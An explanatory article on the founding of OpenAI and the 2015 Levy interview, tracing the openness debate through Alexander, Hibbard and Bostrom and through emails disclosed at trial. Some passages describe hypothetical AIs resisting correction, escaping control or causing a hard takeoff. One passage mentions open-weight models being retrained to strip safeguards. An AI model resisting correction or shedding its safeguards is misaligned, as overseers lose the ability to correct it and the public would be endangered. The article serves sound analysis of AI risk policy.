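# Steven Levy's December 2015 interview with Elon Musk and Sam Altman on the launch of OpenAI

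## The launch of OpenAI and the fears behind it

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders announced it on 11 December 2015, and the journalist Steven Levy published an interview with its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the same day. The interview, "How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over", appeared in Backchannel, a technology magazine on Medium. Musk and Altman argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would be safer in many hands than in a few.

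Musk was already famous as chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Altman ran Y Combinator, a start-up accelerator that gives very young companies a small investment and a lot of advice in return for a share of the business. Levy had made a career of profiling technology companies on the verge of something big. Longreads observed this in *What OpenAI Really Wants* (2023), when he returned to OpenAI for a Wired cover story.

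The interview is valuable largely because it predates the quarrel between Musk and Altman. In 2024 Musk sued Altman and OpenAI over what the founders had promised one another. He lost in May 2026, when a jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). By then everyone involved had a large financial stake in how they remembered 2015. The vocabulary had also changed. Musk repeatedly called OpenAI a "charity" in his testimony, a word that does not appear in the launch announcement, according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. The interview was also publicity for Musk and Altman, who were trying to hire researchers away from much richer employers.

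### The announcement

Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, a research scientist formerly at Google, signed the launch post. OpenAI (2015) described itself there as a nonprofit research company that would develop AI to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to earn a financial return. Brockman and Sutskever justified this structure by arguing that when very capable AI arrived, the world would need a leading laboratory that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest.

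They called what they were expecting "human-level AI". The usual name today is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people can. OpenAI had adopted that name in its mission statement by the time it had 60 staff. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, lies further off.

The post was more guarded about openness than its readers noticed. It does not contain the phrase "open source", which describes work published so that anyone may use and change it. OpenAI said it would share any patents and would "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, but it did not promise publication. Within hours, reporters described a firmer commitment. Levy wrote in his opening paragraph that OpenAI vowed to make its results public and its patents royalty-free. The blogger pbokelly (2015) copied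 out that paragraph three days later in *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers*. Fortune (2015) reported that any advances would become publicly available.

The word "safely" is missing from the launch announcement now on OpenAI's site, in which the founders hope to see AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The sentence ends "as is possible safely" in the copy that Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, posted on launch day for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. It ends the same way in a copy dated the following day, Brockman and Sutskever (2015), in *OpenAI wants to ensure artificial intelligence becomes an "extension of individual human wills"*. But "safely" was absent when the blogger Scott Alexander quoted the line on 17 December, in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). OpenAI may therefore have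 changed the sentence within its first week, although Alexander was splicing two passages together and could have trimmed it himself. The word matters because it meant the founders were proposing to spread AI only as far as safety allowed.

### The pledge and the payments

Nine donors backed the project: Musk; Altman; Brockman; Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn; Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal; Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator; YC Research, Y Combinator's research arm; and two companies, Amazon Web Services and Infosys. According to the announcement, they had together committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Levy wrote of "more than a billion dollars", payable over a long period. Fortune's reporter wrongly described the billion as already donated.

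Musk proposed the $1 billion figure, which was both a promise of funding and a signal to the rest of the industry. Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them by email that they would sound hopeless, according to OpenAI's public reply to his lawsuit (OpenAI, 2024). Fortune (2024) printed more of the email, in which Musk compared the new laboratory with what Google and Facebook were spending. After proposing to announce $1 billion, he added, "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

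In a motion asking the court to reject Musk's claims before trial, OpenAI (2025) said it had received about $133.2 million in charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020, about 13 per cent of the sum announced.

The amount Musk says he gave OpenAI has shrunk over the years. In March 2023 he tweeted that it was about $100 million (Fortune, 2023). In a later television interview he said it was "on the order of $50 million", according to The Tribune, which added that TechCrunch could trace only $15 million in public filings. In *Complaint* (2024), which opened his first lawsuit, Musk claimed more than $44 million. Testifying in 2026, he put the figure at $38 million, according to The Verge's trial notes, *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026).

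Arithmetic explains part of the difference between $44 million and $38 million. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* of January 2026, counted payments of $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and a further $12.7 million for office rent. The last quarterly payment came in May 2017, so five of them plus the rent would make $37.7 million. Musk's complaint lists over $15 million for 2016, nearly $20 million for 2017 and about $3.5 million for each of the next two years. Those later sums look like the rent, because the judge put his payments after he left the board in 2018 at just under $10 million, all of it for office space. The disagreement is therefore about 2016 and 2017, for which Musk claimed about $35 million and the judge's figures allow about $28 million. She did not reconcile the totals. The four Tesla cars that The Republic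 listed separately from his cash gifts were worth far too little to account for the difference.

TechCrunch may have found so little because Musk gave the money indirectly. He first paid through YC.org, which accepted donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption, and later through donor-advised funds. These are charitable accounts in which the fund's sponsor owns the money and the donor can only recommend where it goes.

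Musk testified that he stopped so far short of $1 billion because he "lost confidence" in OpenAI's leadership, Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reported. OpenAI says he withheld funds during negotiations over a for-profit company in which he wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. The judge quoted a September 2017 email in which Musk refused to pay any more until the others committed themselves to the nonprofit. The email partly supports his account, but he had made his last quarterly payment four months earlier. Neither account explains why the other donors gave only about $95 million between them. The announcement had set no schedule for the pledge, and OpenAI soon began looking for investors instead. In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion on its own.

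### What Altman and Musk had said about AI

In February 2015, nearly ten months before the launch, Altman set out his fears in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He called the development of "superhuman machine intelligence", his term for superintelligence, "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen, but unlikely to kill everyone.

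Altman argued that a machine could be dangerous without being malevolent. Developers usually give a learning program a "fitness function", a measure of success to maximize, and he had learned as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory that programs often do this in ways nobody predicted. Most goals, pursued far enough, could use resources that people are using. A sufficiently capable program might then wipe people out as a side effect, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without ill will. He would not guess at a date and thought ten years and a hundred years were both defensible. But he warned that progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", leaving little time to react.

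In a second part, published soon afterwards, he asked governments to have regulators periodically inspect the capabilities of companies working on superhuman AI and require safeguards, such as doing the riskiest development on computers with no network connection. He wrote that companies should not have to disclose how their systems worked, and pointed out that governments had classified privately developed knowledge before when it put many lives at risk. Nine months later he was co-chair of a laboratory with "open" in its name, and neither post explains this change in his attitude to secrecy.

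Altman returned to the theme at a conference that June. According to Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, he said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", with some great companies in the meantime. The remark sounds like a joke, but he also said that in President Obama's place he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research.

Musk's public warnings were just as stark. He had called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat", and the introductory *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes this line alongside similar ones from Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates. To address the problem, he had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for grants to researchers, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's dense book on the subject, *Superintelligence*,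 had become a best-seller, as The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported weeks before the launch. Altman had recommended the book in his February post.

Many people did not share these fears. Three days after the launch, Lashinsky (2015) wrote in *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines* that, judging by history, humans eventually harness their technology. He cited the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who had replied to Bostrom that AI would empower people, not exterminate them.

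Musk was also worried about Google in particular. In January 2014 news broke that Google was buying DeepMind, a London company then among the most advanced in AI. The purchase is public record, but the rest of this account comes from Musk's complaint. In it, he says that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, alerted him to the dangers of AI in 2012, and that he raised them with Larry Page, then the head of Google, in 2013. Page replied that if machines replaced humanity, it would just be the next stage of evolution, and called Musk a "specist" for siding with his own species. When Musk heard of the planned purchase, he and the PayPal co-founder Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to buy DeepMind first. Musk told Hassabis in an hour-long call that Page should not control the future of AI, but Hassabis went ahead with the sale to Google.

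Musk told the jury much the same in 2026. He said he had wanted a "counterweight" to a company with all the money, computers and talent, according to AI Central's *A Billion-Dollar Myth*. But his testimony, even under oath, doesn't independently confirm his account of a private argument with Page. The general concern about Google is better documented than the quarrel. In a February 2018 email that OpenAI later published, Musk assessed the laboratory's chances of being "a counterweight to Google". Gonzalez Rogers also listed as an undisputed fact that the founders wanted "someone other than Google" to develop AGI.

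### Two fears

These statements contain two different fears, and they are easy to confuse because both concern control.

One fear is that nobody will control the AI. Its makers fail to solve what researchers call the control problem, how to make a very capable AI do what its makers intend, and the machine pursues some other end at humanity's expense. Almost all of Altman's February post is about this. The other fear is that a single company or person will own a machine that does exactly what its owner wishes, and nobody else will have anything to match it. Musk's plea to Hassabis reflects this second fear. So does Altman's testimony at the trial, reported by Ruwitch (2026) in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*. Altman said the founders felt no single person should control AGI, and by then the person he had in mind was Musk.

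A careless monopolist could bring about both dangers, as Musk's story about Page illustrates. In Musk's telling, Page would own the technology and did not much mind if it replaced people. The launch post combines the two worries when it mentions the harm AI could do if "built or used incorrectly".

The remedies, however, conflict. Publishing the research weakens a monopoly, because rivals can build the same AI, but it does nothing in itself to make the AI obey, and it gives many more people the chance to build it badly. Alexander made this point with a parable within a week of the launch. In it, the authorities want to stop any one country from monopolising atomic weapons, so they send every household instructions for a cheap bomb that usually blows up the hemisphere if the builder makes a mistake. No country gets a monopoly, but both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

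Levy's headline about computers taking over and his opening reference to the "scary prospect" of machines surpassing human intelligence both express a fear of losing control. But the measures he listed in response, making results public and patents royalty-free, are the sort one would choose to prevent a monopoly.

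## What Musk and Altman told Levy about open AI

Musk and Altman's answer to the conflict between spreading AI and controlling it was that many AIs would keep one another in check. Alexander quoted abridged versions of several of their exchanges with Levy in his Slate Star Codex essay. Bostrom and Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, each preserve a little more.

### Many AIs or few

When Levy asked how the project had come about, Musk gave a philosophical answer. He said there were two schools of thought, one favouring many AIs and the other a small number, and "we think probably many is good". He added that it was also good to tie AI to "an extension of individual human will".

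Altman said AI should empower individuals and be free to everyone, rather than be one entity a million times more powerful than any human. He also thought OpenAI's nonprofit status would help, because OpenAI could do whatever it believed was best for humanity, while a company like Google had shareholders to enrich. Having no shareholders removes one motive for secrecy, but it doesn't show that publishing is best for humanity.

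*Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) reports that Musk and Altman decided to found OpenAI at a small dinner in Palo Alto, where they concluded that many competing AI systems would be safer than a few controlled by big corporations. Musk told Isaacson that they wanted "something like a Linux version of AI", referring to the free operating system that thousands of programmers maintain together. He also hoped that AIs bound closely to people would be less likely to develop goals of their own. This later became one of his reasons for founding Neuralink, which makes brain implants.

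Musk also told Levy that "the best defense against the misuse of AI" was to put it in as many people's hands as possible. The remark appears in a longer passage from the biography that the blogger Greenspun copied out in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* quotes both this remark and the next sentence, in which Musk reasoned that if everyone had AI powers, no small group could have an "AI superpower".

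Levy asked whether OpenAI's work could surpass human intelligence. Altman expected that it would, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone", not only by Google. He said twice that whatever the group developed would be available to everyone. These statements went well beyond the launch post and covered even the superhuman AI that Altman had warned about in February.

Altman qualified the promise by saying that people who repurposed OpenAI's work would not have to share the result. He was describing a permissive licence, which lets people keep their changes private. Linux has a "copyleft" licence, which requires anyone who distributes a changed version to publish its source code. Under Altman's terms, Google could have taken everything OpenAI published, improved it with its own data and computers, and kept the better version to itself. The promise to share bound only OpenAI,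 and it would have done less to keep AIs equal than Musk's comparison with Linux suggests.

Openness also helped with hiring. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* records that three days before the launch, Musk told Altman by email that the whole point of the announcement was "to attract top talent". AI researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations with colleagues and future employers. Bostrom points out that this gives a laboratory a non-altruistic reason to be open. Musk and Altman therefore had a reason to advertise openness whether or not the safety argument was sound, though the email doesn't show that the argument was insincere.

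### The "Dr. Evil" exchange

Levy then asked whether OpenAI wouldn't be empowering him if he were Dr. Evil, the villain who tries to take over the world in the Austin Powers films. Musk called it an excellent question that they had debated quite a bit, and Altman answered it.

Altman did not deny that Dr. Evil would get the AI. He argued that most humans are good and can together contain the villains, and he expected "many, many AIs" to work to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. If there were instead a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, he said, nothing could counteract it if it "goes off the rails" or Dr. Evil gets hold of it.

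Altman's warning about a single dominant AI is hard to dispute. But he also said a world of many AIs was "far more likely" than a world with one, which sounds like a forecast. If many AIs were coming anyway, OpenAI did not need to give its work away to make that happen.

The comparison with human society also depends on three premises. People must be able to control the AIs they use, because otherwise a good person's AI is no safer than Dr. Evil's. The AIs must be roughly equal in capability, because many weak AIs cannot restrain a vastly stronger one. Finally, defence must keep up with attack.

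The premise about defence is seldom tested in human society, because one criminal can usually do only limited damage before others step in. Bostrom imagines an exception, a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to guard against. Suppose one person in a million would release it. If only ten people can make it, probably nobody will release it, but if ten million can, about ten will, and everyone else's good intentions will offer no protection.

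### Alexander's reply

Alexander's essay, published six days after the interview, mainly attacked the premise that someone would control a superintelligence. He complained that both sides of the conversation discussed who would "use" one "as if it were a microwave". He thought it very unlikely that anyone would control the first superintelligence, so he wrote that if Dr. Evil managed to use one, we should "cry tears of joy and declare victory". This was slightly unfair to Altman, who had allowed that an AI might go wrong. But Altman's remedy was to have more AIs, which somebody would also have to control.

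Alexander replaced Dr. Evil with a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and he will test his for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves years, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped the race would be unfair, because the best researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good, giving him a lead he could use for safety work. Publishing removes that lead, because when Dr. Good works out the principles of AI and posts them while holding off on building anything dangerous, Dr. Amoral downloads them and switches on his supercomputer.

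How much this matters depends partly on how quickly AI advances. Alexander feared a hard takeoff, a very fast jump from AI below human level to AI far above it. In his example, an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and is building a ring around the sun by 1 February. Giving everyone an AI would then be pointless, because there would be hardly any time in which people "had" them.

He based his case for a hard takeoff on evolution. It took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only a few tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. On a made-up scale with modern humans at 100, a cow might score 90 and *Homo erectus* 99.9, so almost everything that makes humans powerful lies in the last tenth of a point. He suspected that evolution had made this gain with crude tricks such as bigger brains, and that the width of the birth canal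 had stopped it from going further. Programmers don't have that limit, so once they understood the principles of a cow's intelligence, they might reach human level by simulating more neurons, and superintelligence by simulating ten times as many again.

A hard takeoff would make the control problem worse. Alexander's everyday example was Google Maps, which occasionally directed people off a cliff even after years of work by excellent engineers. Google patches such errors, but an AI more powerful than its makers might resist the patch. A smart AI could understand that its makers had intended something else and still not care. Researchers could learn little from tests on a cow-level AI about how it would behave once it was superhuman and had many more ways to cause trouble.

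### Where openness would help

Suppose Dr. Good discovers how to build an AI that breaks into computers better than any human expert and can help design its successors. Whether he should publish the method depends on how fast such AIs improve and whether people can control them.

If AI improves slowly and obeys its users, publishing it is a good idea. Banks and hospitals can download it and use it to find and fix their own weak points. Dr. Evil can download it too, but his targets have had it for just as long, and nobody has a version years ahead of everyone else's. Alexander agreed that OpenAI's plan made the most sense under these conditions.

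If AIs improve slowly but are hard to control, it is less clear whether publication helps. In this case, some copies start breaking into systems that their users never told them to attack. People can still shut them down, and publication lets thousands of outsiders study what went wrong. But it also lets careless people keep running the faulty AI, and the banks can no longer trust that AI to guard them. Alexander hardly considered this case because he assumed that people could adjust slowly improving AIs until they cooperated.

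If AIs improve quickly and obey their owners, then within a month an owner can use one to defeat an army. This is the monopoly that Musk feared. Publishing the research would mainly change who gets that monopoly. It would go to whoever had the most computers ready that week, and that could be Levy's villain, Dr. Evil. Alexander conceded that Dr. Evil was a real worry in this case and concluded that nobody should give him research.

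If AIs improve fast and nobody can control them, publishing them is disastrous, because the first person to run one loses control of it before anyone else's AI can respond. The only protection is thorough testing beforehand, and once an AI is published, the least patient person with a supercomputer decides how much testing to do.

Openness is therefore clearly better in only one of the four cases, though this count doesn't measure how likely each case is. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander only asked what would happen if progress were not slow and control were not easy. In the copy of the essay that the Future of Life Institute posted, he wrote more bluntly that he thought the fast and dangerous world was the real one. He did not need to be sure of this, because he considered extinction so much worse than monopoly that even a moderate risk of it would be reason enough to oppose openness.

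But he was too quick to dismiss monopoly. He pointed out that Microsoft Windows seemed unstoppable until Apple and Google outcompeted it, and that governments break up companies that grow too powerful. Both points are reassuring only if AI progresses slowly. He answered "Fine" to the possibility that Google might secretly become stronger than the American government, and asked whether Larry Page would really be a worse ruler than the available politicians. Anyone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be nearly as bad as extinction will find this unsatisfying.

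### The best answers for the founders

On 2 January 2016, Hassabis emailed the essay to Musk, warning that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" and asking for his counter-arguments (Internal Tech Emails, *Steve Jobs and hiring*, 2026). Sutskever privately conceded part of the point, but Musk kept defending openness in public.

He did so in September 2016, when Altman interviewed him for Y Combinator. In the transcript, *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman, 2016), Musk called the "democratization" of AI the best alternative he could think of, and invited others to find a better one. He argued that a very powerful AI in one place would be unstable even if its owner meant well, because a dictator or a foreign intelligence agency could steal it. This is a fair reply to Alexander, who assumed that Dr. Good could keep his secrets. But it supports better security at least as well as it supports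 publication, which would give the AI to the same people who might steal it.

Musk also suggested solving the control problem by connecting people's brains to computers through a link fast enough to merge them with AI. There would then be no separate machine to fear because, in his words, "we are the AI, collectively". This would work only if the link were widely available before superintelligence arrived, and a hard takeoff would leave no time to build it.

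The computer scientist Bill Hibbard gave a stronger reply to Alexander in a March 2016 essay, *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. Hibbard (2016) argued that a hard takeoff was unlikely. The first human-level AI would need computers that only a few institutions could afford, and it would already use them fairly efficiently, so neither the computing power nor the efficiency could suddenly multiply. It would also have to learn by interacting with the world, which takes time. Even adding neurons might be harder than Alexander thought, because larger mammal brains need more connections per neuron as well as more neurons.

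Hibbard concluded that Dr. Amoral could not hide because his project would be too big. Governments could find it and stop it if the public demanded openness. Hibbard also asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good was good. Volkswagen could lie about its emissions software because the code was a trade secret, and a secretive AI laboratory could lie about its software too.

This defence undermines Musk and Altman's "many AIs" argument. If only a few institutions can afford the computers, Dr. Amoral is less dangerous, but most people won't have an AI to match the leaders' either. Hibbard accepted this and expected a few large AIs to shape the world, since an intelligent system earns money that can buy more intelligence. He saw openness as a way for the public to watch those few AIs.

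### Bostrom's analysis

Bostrom published a longer analysis of openness in 2017. He separated the control problem from what he called the political problem, which is how to ensure that those empowered by AI use it for the common good. These correspond to the two fears behind OpenAI, and he found that openness could ease the political problem while making the control problem worse.

He worried most that openness would make the race closer. If the work needed to make an AI safe takes six months and can begin only once the rest of the AI is finished, a laboratory with a year's lead can stop and do it, but a laboratory whose rivals have the same algorithms would be overtaken, perhaps by one that skips the safety work. The same problem arises if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A later critique, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, argued on the same grounds that OpenAI's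 arrival as a serious competitor had made DeepMind more dangerous.

Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check. Openness encourages laboratories to build on the same code, so their AIs may share a flaw and fail together. Competition among AIs also wouldn't necessarily benefit people. Modern humans competed with one another too, and this did little to help the other hominid species living at the time.

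In one of his notes, he uses a simple model to show how openness changes the odds between large and small groups. Suppose building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher hits on any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. Someone working alone for *y* years finds a particular idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. A group of *n* people finds each idea with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*), so the group is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed as someone working alone.

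If *ry* is 0.1, the group has ten members, and five ideas are missing, the group is about 13,000 times as likely to succeed as the person working alone. If other people have published four of the five, it is less than seven times as likely. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, but it shows how openness gives small players a chance, which is what Musk wanted. It also shows how the plan could backfire if computing power is plentiful and the last idea sets off a hard takeoff, because a small group that finds that idea could end up with the monopoly that openness was supposed to prevent. If computing power is scarce, whoever can buy the most of it has the advantage.

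Bostrom still did not oppose openness in general. He thought that laboratories should share safety techniques, and that outsiders might be better than insiders at spotting dangers, because developers easily fool themselves about the safety of what they are building. In slides for a talk, Bostrom (2017) recommended "openness for now", with the ability to stop sharing later. He identified the drawback of this compromise in his paper, which is that nobody can rely on a laboratory's promise to share the finished AI if it can stop sharing whenever it likes.

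Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, proposed that a laboratory could publish the code that defines an AI's objective and withhold the code that pursues it, so that the public could check what the AI was for without being able to run it. Altman's promise to Levy that everything would be available to everyone ruled out such distinctions.

### Open models in 2026

Many companies now release AI models with open weights, which means they publish the trained model's numerical parameters but not necessarily its training data or code. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in Astral Codex Ten in 2026, Alexander described himself as neutral on the subject. He explained that he had objected to OpenAI's original plan because he expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak and make anyone who had them a leading laboratory. He had not foreseen how much would depend on computing power and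 training. People who download a model today can use it but cannot improve it beyond the state of the art.

That makes Dr. Amoral less frightening, much as Hibbard had argued. It also contradicts the premise that the AIs would be roughly equal. Alexander put the best open models about six months behind the best closed ones, and he welcomed the gap. If the leading companies' AIs were under control, there would be six months to warn people about what the open ones would soon be able to do.

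The premise about control is weaker. Alexander wrote that nobody, including the big companies, currently knows how to align AI, which amounts to solving the control problem. Open weights make control harder because anyone can retrain a model to remove its safeguards. For example, if a developer trains its AI never to hack, a stranger can download it and retrain it only to hack.

People still disagree about whether defence can keep up with attack. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) compares the current debate with the one over open-source software in the 1980s, when critics thought computers would be safer if their software stayed secret. Supporters of openness won that argument because developers around the world could find and fix the flaws. The precedent is encouraging, but programmers can read and repair source code, whereas nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights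 in the same way. A model's developer also cannot recall a copy that a criminal has already downloaded.

Alexander expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage with open models, after which governments will panic and ban them. So he expects governments to contain Dr. Evil, whereas Altman had expected other AIs to do it. Alexander is calmer about biological weapons than many people, partly because the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. But the median doesn't reflect the rare large attack, which is what matters here. Alexander also acknowledges that biological attacks are so uncommon, and AI is improving so quickly, that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning before a very large one becomes possible.

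## What the private emails and OpenAI's releases show

Altman's private plans for OpenAI were more guarded than his promise to Levy that whatever it developed would be available to everyone. He set them out in emails that became public through Musk's lawsuit and two posts OpenAI published in its own defence in 2024. The founders did not write the emails for an audience, so they are more candid than an interview. But each side selected emails to support its case, and the founders also discussed their plans in phone calls that left no record.

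### The plans of 2015

On 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to build it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". Its technology would belong "to the world via some sort of nonprofit", and its researchers would earn what they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation".

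Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from law professors, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, prints Altman's email as evidence that the founders wanted to keep AGI away from companies that answer to shareholders. The email supports this only in part, because Altman named one company and did not explain his objection to it. He also didn't mention publishing anything, and the original Manhattan Project was kept secret from the American public that paid for it.

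Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Safety would be "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk answered, "Agree on all."

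Musk and Altman also emphasized individual empowerment in the Levy interview, but a committee of five rich men is poorly suited to that goal. Altman added in the email that they would have "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". So six months before the launch, he and Musk already expected to keep some work private. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a list of the trial exhibits, describes the email at length but omits the sentence about open-sourcing.

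In October, Altman proposed a Safety Board, with himself and Musk as its first members, to act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. On 20 November he suggested putting a similar rule in the bylaws. The board would have to consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. Musk did not comment on the rule, but replied that the laboratory should be independent of Y Combinator and that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders.

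OpenAI (2024) quoted this reply to argue that Musk had questioned the nonprofit from the start. But in another email that month, which The Verge also lists, Musk proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3" (a tax-exempt charity) devoted to strong AI "distributed widely to humanity". He wanted to call it Freemind, because its digital intelligence would be "freely available to all". Musk suggested both structures within a few weeks, so each side can quote him in support of its case.

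The Freemind email is also good evidence that Musk meant what he told Levy about spreading AI widely, since he wasn't trying to impress a journalist when he wrote it. It is weaker evidence that he wanted open source, because people can use a product freely without seeing how it works.

### Sutskever's answer to Alexander

Sutskever drew the same distinction on 2 January 2016, in an email that the Levy interview had indirectly prompted. That morning Musk received an email linking to Alexander's essay, which quoted the interview. The sender's name is redacted in the released copy, but Internal Tech Emails identifies the sender as Hassabis. The sender remarked that Musk, Altman and their colleagues had been giving many interviews "extolling the virtues of open sourcing AI". Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, apparently within six minutes. Sutskever replied to the other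 three 48 minutes later. He was almost certainly answering Alexander, since his reply begins with "The article".

Sutskever fairly summarised Alexander's argument that, in a hard takeoff, if safety makes an AI harder to build, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with plenty of hardware to build an unsafe one. He did not dispute this, and wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, it would "make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied five minutes later with only the word "Yup".

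Altman had told Levy that the AI would be open source. Sutskever kept the promise to share its benefits but not its source. He defended openness only as a way to recruit, and did not mention the theory that many AIs would restrain a bad one. He may have had other reasons, since he was writing a quick reply to one objection. The released emails include no answer from Altman, so they don't show whether he agreed.

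"Yup" is also thin evidence of what Musk believed, because Sutskever had made several points and Musk may have been agreeing with only some of them. Still, Musk had just received a warning against openness and a plan to retreat from it, and he objected to neither. In a March 2024 post, OpenAI cited the exchange as proof that he "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The quotation in the post's main text stops just before the words about recruitment, which are the most awkward for OpenAI.

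A later exchange is better evidence of Musk's view. In March 2016 a fact-checker at Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman drafted an answer and asked Musk whether it matched what he would say. Brockman wrote that OpenAI thought it best to give away its research in the short term, but that later it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. He said OpenAI would always give away the benefits. He found it appealing that many AIs of similar ability could keep a bad actor in check, but "wouldn't claim we have all the answers". Musk replied, "Sounds good." Brockman had stated the exception to sharing in an answer meant for a magazine, so the founders were not trying to hide it.

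By early 2018 Musk had also heard a commercial objection to openness from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI whom Musk had hired for Tesla. Karpathy wrote to him that OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google on its current funding, and that continuing to do research in the open might make things worse, because Google could easily copy any advance and use it on a much larger scale. Musk forwarded the email to OpenAI's leaders and called it "exactly right", although he was mainly endorsing Karpathy's suggestion that Tesla should fund OpenAI.

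These emails became important when Musk sued. In a pretrial ruling, the judge wrote that Musk claimed to have donated on the conditions that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that there was no record of anyone promising Musk to open-source everything, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The released emails support Savitt's claim, but the claim is narrow, since Altman could have promised Musk a good deal of openness without promising to open-source everything.

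Savitt also questioned Musk about "Yup", and asked whether Musk's own AI company, xAI, had made the advanced versions of its Grok model open source. "No, but it will," Musk answered, according to Robertson's trial notes (2026). His answer is better evidence about whether he is consistent than about what the founders agreed in 2015.

### The legal documents

On 8 December 2015, Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the launch post's opening, both of which included the aim of spreading AI "as broadly as possible". The same day, OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware. A copy attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity regulator states that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

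Three days later Altman told Levy, without any such qualification, that OpenAI's work would be available to everyone. The certificate is far more cautious. "Seek to" commits OpenAI only to an effort. "For the public benefit" gives it grounds to withhold something harmful. "When applicable" is the vaguest part, because the certificate does not define it and the directors must interpret it.

The sentence still has some force, because the certificate irrevocably dedicates OpenAI's property to the purposes it lists. OpenAI could easily defend withholding a dangerous model under this wording, but it would have more trouble defending withholding a harmless one just because competitors might profit from it.

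The bylaws took effect on 4 January 2016, two days after Sutskever's email. They did not include the rule on dangerous technology that Altman had proposed in November. The directors had ultimate control of the corporation and could have stopped a release, but the bylaws did not require anyone to ask them first. The founders may have put the rule in the employment contracts or dropped it.

OpenAI made a firmer commitment when it applied for tax exemption in September 2016, eight months after Sutskever had written that it need not share the science. Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that OpenAI told the US Internal Revenue Service that regularly sharing research with the public was "central to the mission". It said it would release its software under open-source licences and did not plan to help develop commercial products.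 It also intended to keep ownership of its intellectual property. Keeping ownership is compatible with open source, because a licence lets others use work that its author still owns, but it also left OpenAI free to license later work to paying customers.

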